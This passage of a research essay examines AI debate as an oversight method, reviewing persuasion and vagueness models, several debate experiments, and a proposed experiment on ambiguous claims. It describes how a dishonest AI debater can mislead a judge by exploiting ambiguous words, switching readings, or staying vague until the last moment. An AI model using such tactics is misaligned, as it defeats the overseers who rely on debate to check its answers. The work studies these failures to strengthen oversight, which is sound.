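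In the simplest version of their model, a message has two parts, and each part is either good or bad. If the promotion is coming, both parts are good. If it isn't, one part is good and the other bad, with either equally likely to be the good one. The interpreter always explains a good part, and truthfully says it is good every time a promotion is coming and half the time when it isn't. The employee can't make sense of the other part and doesn't ask why nobody explained it.

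If the employee's prior for a promotion is one third, this explanation raises it to one half, which is enough to make the employee work harder. The employee hears the same explanation when no promotion is coming. When the message has more parts to choose from, the trick works on listeners who start out more sceptical. With four parts, it always succeeds if the prior is at least 1/7, and with ten parts, if the prior is at least 1/253.

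An opponent could show that no promotion was coming by explaining a single bad part, and if one was coming, there would be no bad part to find. Competition favours the truth here, unlike in the entrepreneur example, because the explanations have to be accurate. Much therefore depends in a debate on whether the judge can check an interpretation. If the judge can, the honest debater only has to supply what its opponent left out. Otherwise, the two sides may just cancel each other out.

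### Being vague on purpose

A debater can also avoid saying anything definite. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) found in an experiment that people with bad news profited from vague messages, because some recipients didn't think about why a message was vague. When messages had to be precise, they were easier to interpret, but fewer kinds of sender disclosed anything. A debate rule against vague claims might likewise lead debaters to refuse to answer more often.

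*Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2008) explains how vagueness depends on conflict. In its model, the truth is either 0 or 1, and a speaker who knows it sends a message anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener may interpret the message as slightly higher or lower than the speaker meant, and then estimates the truth. The speaker wants this estimate to exceed the truth by an amount *b*.

When the truth is 1, the speaker always says 1. When the truth is 0 and *b* is small, the speaker says 0. But with a larger *b*, the speaker may say a number closer to 1, which makes the two cases harder to tell apart. For example, if *b* is 0.5, the typical error in interpretation is 0.5, and the listener's prior for 1 is 75%, the speaker says 0.26 when the truth is 0.

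Some vagueness can help both speaker and listener. Suppose the truth is 0 and *b* is 0.6, so the speaker wants the estimate to be 0.6. If the listener understood every message perfectly, the speaker would have to choose between estimates of 0 and 1. Since 1 is closer to 0.6, the speaker would always say 1 and the listener would learn nothing. When messages are open to interpretation, the speaker can choose one that leads to an estimate between 0 and 1, and the listener learns a little.

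This benefit disappears once *b* reaches the listener's prior of 75%. A debater who has to defend a false claim wants the judge to be certain of it, which corresponds to *b* = 1. The model therefore suggests that a judge would learn nothing from a single debater's vague claims. The model doesn't include an opponent who could ask the speaker to be more precise.

### Not knowing which words the other person knows

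Blume and Board (2013) look at a different problem in *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*. A hardware store customer who wants a bow saw but doesn't know the name might ask for a hacksaw. The clerk has to guess whether the customer wants a hacksaw or is using the nearest word they know. The customer may not know what the clerk knows about the customer's vocabulary, the clerk may not know what the customer thinks the clerk knows, and so on.

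When a customer and a clerk want the same thing, uncertainty about vocabulary does almost no harm on average, as long as the clerk nearly always knows which words the customer can use. But if their interests differ, communication can fail completely, even if they know each other's vocabulary, know that they know it, and so on for any finite number of steps.

In Blume and Board's example, two players, a speaker and a listener, can each take a risk or play safe. Only the speaker can see whether conditions are right. If they are, both players do best when both take the risk, but a player who takes it alone loses heavily. The speaker still gains a little if the listener takes the risk alone, so the speaker will encourage the listener to take it even when planning to play safe.

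A listener who suspects the speaker had no other message to send will play safe. A speaker who thinks the listener may suspect this will also play safe, but will still send the encouraging message. A listener who realises this will play safe, and the same reasoning applies at every further level of what each knows about the other's knowledge.

Debaters also want the judge to believe them whatever the truth is. But a judge doesn't have to share a risk with a debater, so this collapse need not happen in a debate. People with opposed interests may need to know much more about each other's language than people who are cooperating, and this more general point does seem relevant to debate. In Halpern and Kets's model, where nobody chooses signals strategically, the second level of belief was enough.

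The customer could begin by listing the words they know. Blume and Board reply that this could take many rounds if the vocabulary is large, and would leave less time for the request. A debater with forty words would have the same difficulty.

### When ambiguity helps

Cooperative speakers often use ambiguous words because those words are shorter. In *Signaling Under Uncertainty*, Brochhagen models a speaker who can use either a short word with two meanings or a longer expression with one. The short word is worth using if the speaker is fairly sure which meaning the listener will expect; otherwise, the longer expression is safer. People who talk repeatedly can learn what to expect from each other and use short words more often.

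Brochhagen assumes that speakers gain nothing by deceiving listeners. This is roughly true of an honest debater, who can save space with short words when the judge will guess the right meaning, but not of the opponent, who can use the same words to mislead.

Ambiguity can also help people coordinate. In an example from Crescenzi, a central banker announces that interest rates will stay the same if growth is "sustained". Each firm has its own idea of how much growth counts as sustained, so the public speech works like a private message to each firm. Firms that base their plans on these messages can sometimes get results that no clear public announcement would allow. Two debaters can't both benefit this way, because in a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss.

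### What the judge could ask

The listener in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model compares the interpretations offered but doesn't consider why someone is offering them or come up with new ones, while a judge who asks questions can do both.

General suspicion probably isn't enough to keep a judge from being misled. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider a listener who demands that interpretations fit the evidence better when they come from persuaders with a known bias. This listener reacts less to all evidence, including evidence that should change their mind, and a persuader can still mislead them. In a debate, both sides want to win, so the judge would have to be equally suspicious of the honest debater.

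Holding debaters to their earlier statements may not be enough either. In another version of the model, new data arrive over time and persuaders must never contradict themselves. They can get around this rule by first saying that the data show nothing yet, then giving their preferred interpretation just before the listener decides. A saved copy of a debater who did this would give consistent answers under cross-examination but tell the judge nothing useful.

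A better question would be what the debater would have said if the evidence had been different. Ispano (2023), in *The perils of a coherent narrative*, studies a listener who accepts an interpretation only if it gets the overall frequency of each kind of news right. Suppose Pat knows that 35% of funds have high returns. The broker can still say that all good funds and 19% of bad ones do, because that puts the overall frequency close enough to 35%. But then a fund with low returns must be bad, so the broker can't use high returns to sell one fund and also explain away the low returns of another.

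Cross-examination could apply this test to AI debaters. Before showing a debater the fund's returns, the system would save a copy of the debater and ask the copy what high and low returns would each mean. Even a copy trying to sell the fund in either case can't honestly call both results good news, because the two answers must average out to the prior of 20%. If the debater later gives a different interpretation, its opponent can quote the copy.

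This works only for evidence that the debaters haven't seen yet, or that developers can remove from a model's context. Even then, the model may have learned about the evidence in training. AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists as an open problem how well debate protocols work when AI systems with their own objectives choose what information to reveal, and under what assumptions the protocols fail.

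## What debate experiments show about ambiguity

An experiment can show how often unclear wording misleads a judge only if some of its questions or claims are unclear. Most researchers try to leave out unclear questions because they need an answer key to tell whether the judge was right. The OpenAI debates of 2019 and 2020 involved plenty of ambiguity but produced no success rates. Later experiments have success rates but rarely record how the judge interpreted a sentence.

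### Errors that researchers traced to wording

In 2023, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on a university debating team, to debate and judge questions about short stories. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer only half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

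The debates used only questions for which everyone who read the story without a time limit had chosen the marked answer, while most people who had only 45 seconds had got it wrong. The debaters argued over the marked answer and the wrong answer that readers had most often named as the best distractor.

The researchers tagged each wrong verdict with one or more causes. In 13% of the debates with wrong verdicts, the question rested on a false assumption or the marked answer was plainly wrong. In 17%, the judge misread or misinterpreted the question, and in 8%, the question depended on slight differences in meaning. These percentages are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts, which would make the counts three, four and two. Because the tags can overlap, problems with the question or its wording contributed to between four and nine of the 24, or 3% to 6% of all the debates.

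Even that range is a generous estimate of how many errors ambiguity caused, since a judge can misread a clear question. Other mistakes were more common. The honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates the judge got wrong, and the judge missed a clear argument in 38%.

The debaters' ratings suggest a larger problem. They found one in ten of the marked answers completely arguable and thought about another 3% were probably or definitely wrong. If an arguable answer has an even chance of being right, even an ideal judge would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time. Flawed questions could then explain 7.5 of the 16 percentage points by which judges fell short of perfect accuracy. The true share may be smaller, because debaters can sometimes guess the intended answer to a question they consider flawed.

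The error analysis also misses any ambiguity that pushed the judge towards the answer marked correct. One question asked why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. One debater said that Pashkov wanted a scapegoat, and quoted a scene in which he leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The other said that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, and quoted him telling the buyers, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." "Why" could mean the reason Pashkov gave or the plan he carried out, and he may have had both motives. The judge gave the scapegoat answer a probability of 99%. That answer was marked correct, so there was no error to prompt anyone to check whether the judge and the losing debater had read the question in the same way.

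The participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each debater focused on facts or on semantics. Comparing these ratings between right and wrong verdicts would be an easy way to check whether wrong verdicts are more common when debaters argue about meaning.

### Choosing claims that someone can check

The 2025 study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The researchers had GPT-4o select the claims using six criteria, which excluded vague claims and those with unclear references or terms too broad to verify. They then reviewed the results by hand.

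The judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% with the single adviser. Sceptics improved with either method, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

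Some claims that survived the screening can still be read in different ways. One example is "Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread." "Stealth" could cover only infected people who never develop symptoms, or also those who haven't developed them yet, and "minor" has no clear limit. A judge could reasonably accept the claim on the narrow reading and reject it on the wide one. Sorting judges by their views doesn't solve this, because sceptics and believers may differ both in their priors and in what they mean by a word like "effective".

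The debaters seem to have argued mostly about evidence. The researchers had two models label the persuasion strategies. Both found conflicting evidence in about two thirds of debates, but applied the category for inconsistencies and fallacies to only 7% to 8%. This is some sign that debaters seldom accused each other of shifting a meaning, though the models could easily have missed a shift that nobody pointed out.

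*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoids disputed labels more thoroughly. Its researchers found that most available benchmarks were either too easy or noisily labelled, so they used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 set. A program counts as correct if it passes the tests, and a puzzle answer counts as correct if it matches a hidden grid exactly.

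In this version of debate, one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they identify right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five debater-judge pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. For one of the three pairs that improved, a simpler prompt halved the gain. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

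Automatic marking doesn't remove every question of interpretation. In an ARC puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. More than one rule may fit, but only the designer's rule leads to the hidden answer grid. If a critic defends an answer that follows from another rule, the computer marks the critic wrong, and nobody finds out that the examples were ambiguous.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. This result may not carry over to claims in ordinary language. A critic can report in one sentence that a program fails on a particular input, and a reply can't change what happened. But when a claim has two readings, one debater asks for a definition in the later rounds and the other switches to a more convenient reading.

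### A rule to keep debaters from agreeing in different words

When researchers assign the sides, models trained to be truthful may also drift towards the same position and describe it differently, which leaves the judge with nothing to decide. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* introduced an "argumentation requirement" in October 2026 to stop debaters from exploiting linguistic ambiguity in this way.

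They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies, one true and one false in each pair. Every pair also belongs to a pair of general positions. For supersonic aircraft, the true position is that people have built them and the false one is that nobody has built one that flies reliably. One of the specific pairs is about American policy in the 1970s:

- **True statement:** The United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained the existing market.
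- **False statement:** The United States paid for exploratory research, then changed its priorities after concluding that such flights were not viable.

A truthful debater could make a good case for the "false" statement, since the US government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971. The opposing debater could admit this and still point to the ban, so both statements could be more or less true. The requirement prevents this by making whoever defends the false statement argue throughout as if nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

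The rule therefore fixes each debater's overall position before the debate, much as writing down the meaning of X did in the X1/X2 game, but it doesn't fix the meaning of individual words. A debater could dismiss one aircraft as not "reliable" because it crashed, and another because it lost money, without departing from its assigned position. The true statement isn't fully precise either, since the American ban covered only flights over land.

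Other pairs are similarly ambiguous. In one, the choice is whether the scientist Jacob Hanna specialises in synthetic embryo models or focuses his research on genetic disorders in early embryos, and a scientist could do both. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no subject experts checked them.

Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while the accuracy of those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate may be partly luck, because those judges started below 50% and would have gained almost nine points on average by guessing again. Another group of judges read a debate on one subtopic, then answered a question about a related one, and got 58.4% right, which was not significantly better than chance.

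The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

Every condition in the study includes the argumentation requirement, so we don't know how often debaters would have converged without it, or whether it made the judges more accurate. It may have made judging easier, because the dishonest side had to defend a more extreme position than the statement itself required. Generating the same debates without the requirement and counting how often both sides accept both statements would show how often debaters converge without it.

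### Questions on which models disagree

Researchers can also look for questions that already divide capable models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave difficult multiple-choice questions to pairs of strong models. They kept 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and exactly one chose the reference answer.

In their method, each model looks for the "crux" (meaning the premise, step or subquestion on which the disagreement depends) and may then adopt the other's answer rather than having to defend a fixed side. After up to five turns, a much weaker model gives the verdict. It was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate and 57.0% after reading separate arguments from two advisers that never replied to each other.

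The judge had little effect on this result. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge, when checked more closely, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. So its accuracy mostly reflects how often the models agreed on the reference answer.

Choosing questions this way probably increases the share of ambiguous ones, because two capable models have more reason to disagree about an unclear question than a clear one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that natural disagreements may not always have a well-defined right answer. Looking for the crux might be a good way to handle these cases. In the iceberg debate, for instance, the two sides could discover that one means the ice alone and the other means the ice and the air.

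But the study measures which models changed their answers and in which direction, so it doesn't distinguish a model that switches because a word has become clear from one that has found a mistake in its reasoning. If both models settle on a sensible reading that the examiner didn't intend, the study counts this as a failure.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as "Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) a threat to humanity?" These questions have no agreed answers, so the researchers couldn't measure whether the judge was right and instead measured which debater persuaded it.

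Four models first gave their own views, then debated in pairs with a weaker model as the judge. They were more persuasive when they defended the view they had started with. But when another model compared single arguments without seeing the debates, it rated the arguments that models made against their own views as clearer and more relevant. Who was arguing often made little difference to the judge, which chose the same side about 84% of the time when the same question came up in different simultaneous debates.

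Before the debates, Carro and colleagues reworded their 300 questions and dropped the 155 on which at least one of the four models changed its answer. If the models had changed their answers independently and equally often, each would have done so on about 17% of the questions. If they tended to change their answers on the same questions, the figure for each model would be higher.

The researchers dropped these questions because they wanted models with stable beliefs, but those questions would be the natural place to look for ambiguity. A new wording may have suggested another sense of "threat", or the model may have had no firm view. Asking the model to explain both answers could help show which happened.

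The remaining 145 questions can still mix differences in values with differences in meaning. Two debaters might agree on the probability that AGI will cause a catastrophe and disagree only about how high that probability must be for AGI to count as a threat.

### What screening removes and what it leaves

Requiring readers to agree on an answer does remove some ambiguity. Suppose that a share *s* of readers take a question as its writer meant it, and that the rest take it in a sense that leads to another answer. If *n* readers all have to choose the marked answer, the question passes with probability *sⁿ*, ignoring other mistakes:

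| Readers who take the intended sense | Passes with three readers | Passes with five readers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% |

Questions that split readers evenly almost disappear, but most questions with an unusual second reading stay. Michael and colleagues drew 59% of their questions from a set with three readers and the rest from a set with five, so it isn't surprising that their debaters still found some answers arguable.

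A dishonest debater may need only an unusual reading of a claim to argue for the wrong answer. Readers who assume the ordinary sense may never notice the other one, but a debater who has to defend that answer has a strong incentive to find it and show it to the judge. The OpenAI team found this with several of its physics puzzles.

More importantly, screening applies to the question, not to the claims debaters make about it. Everyone may agree on what "Does the water spill over?" means and still be misled by "the iceberg's displacement increases". Filtering the questions can't remove this ambiguity, because the debaters introduce it. The experiments probably contain some of it, but verdicts and confidence ratings can't show how much.

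The 84% accuracy in the 2023 debates gives a rough limit on how much shifting meanings hurt the judges. All sources of error together lowered accuracy by 16 points, so shifting meanings can't have lowered it by more than that on balance. But the limit applies to those debaters, who could quote the story and had judges who asked them questions. Debaters trained over thousands of rounds might be much better at finding phrases that mislead.

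Language models are not yet an obvious way to screen out ambiguous questions. Suppose that 20 out of 100 questions are ambiguous, and that a model flags 70% of these, which is within the range that Su and Cardie often found, and 30% of the clear ones. Removing everything it flags leaves 62 questions, of which six, or about one in ten, are still ambiguous. The 30% false-alarm rate is invented, and newer models may do better than those in the study.

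A judge that recognizes a question as ambiguous may still be unable to predict which reading people will choose. In the COVID-19 study, people and GPT-4o judged the same debates and agreed 67.9% of the time. Each was right in about 70% of debates, so they would have agreed about 58% of the time even if their errors had been unrelated. Shared readings could explain some of the extra ten percentage points, but so could some claims being harder for everyone.

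The work on words for probability measured readings more directly, by comparing the numbers that models and people attach to a word such as "possible". A similar test of the key terms in a debate would be a better measure of shared readings than agreement on the verdict.

### An experiment that varies readings and priors separately

To find out how much harm ambiguity does, researchers would have to control judges' readings of a claim and their priors independently. The design proposed below uses an invented passport office so that judges can't already know the facts.

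A traveller wants to know whether a new passport will arrive in time for a flight in two weeks. The debaters can see the passport office's records, but the judge can't. One debater claims that "a new passport takes at most two weeks". Processing takes twelve days and the post takes four, so the claim is true if only processing counts and false if the post counts too. The traveller needs the passport in hand, so the correct verdict is "false".

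1. **Set the reading.** Each judge gets a short guide to the office. One version uses "takes" for processing alone, and the other includes the post. Chance decides which version a judge gets.
2. **Set the prior.** The guide also says that the office has met the two-week limit in either 20% or 80% of past cases. This figure has to refer to the same sense of "takes" as the rest of the guide, because otherwise a change in the reading would change the prior as well.
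3. **Vary what the debaters know.** In half the debates, both debaters see the judge's guide and can predict how the judge will read the claim.
4. **Measure both.** The judge gives a probability before and after the debate, and then says whether the claim would be true in several other cases, such as ten days of processing and two in the post, or thirteen and three. These questions come last so that they don't alert the judge to the ambiguity.

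For a judge who updates correctly, the expected result follows from Bayes' rule:

p / (1 − p) = L × π / (1 − π)

Here π is the judge's prior and *p* is the probability after the debate. L is how many times more likely the debaters' evidence is if the claim is true, in the judge's sense, than if it is false. Suppose L is 6 for judges who count only processing and 1/2 for those who include the post. Their final probabilities would then be:

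| Judge's reading | Prior of 20% | Prior of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Processing only | 60% | 96% |
| Processing and post | 11% | 67% |

Changing the prior multiplies the judge's odds by 16 under either reading, and changing the reading multiplies them by 12 under either prior. Real judges may not follow this pattern. Someone who expects the office to be slow might include the post regardless of the guide, because that reading supports what they already believe. The effect of the guide would then depend on the prior, and the judge's answers about the other cases would show why.

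The experiment also needs debates about an exact claim, such as "The passport will reach the traveller within fourteen days of posting the form." The two versions of the guide should then make little difference to how judges understand the claim, while judges' priors should still matter. Comparing accuracy on the ambiguous and exact wordings would measure how much ambiguity reduces it, which none of the experiments above can do. The experiment would need many different claims, with about half of them true in the intended sense, so that judges couldn't do well by always rejecting them.

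Each person should judge only one debate, since anyone who has noticed the trick once will look for it again. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 75% takes about 150 judges per group. The same 300 people could be used for all the main comparisons, because each factor is randomized separately. Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another would take about four times as many people. The October 2026 study had 507 human participants, so at least the main comparisons are feasible.

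AI judges would be cheaper but harder to interpret. That study also gave models a prior belief in their instructions and told them to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. When the belief was false, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. The researchers point out that such results may partly reflect how models handle conflicting instructions. A model given a guide to the passport office might likewise follow the guide without understanding the claim in that sense, so its answers about the other cases would matter even more.

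Step 3 tests whether predicting the judge's reading can replace sharing it when both sides can use the prediction. If judges do as well in these debates as with the exact wording, prediction is enough for the honest side. If they do worse than when neither debater has seen the guide, prediction helps the dishonest side more.
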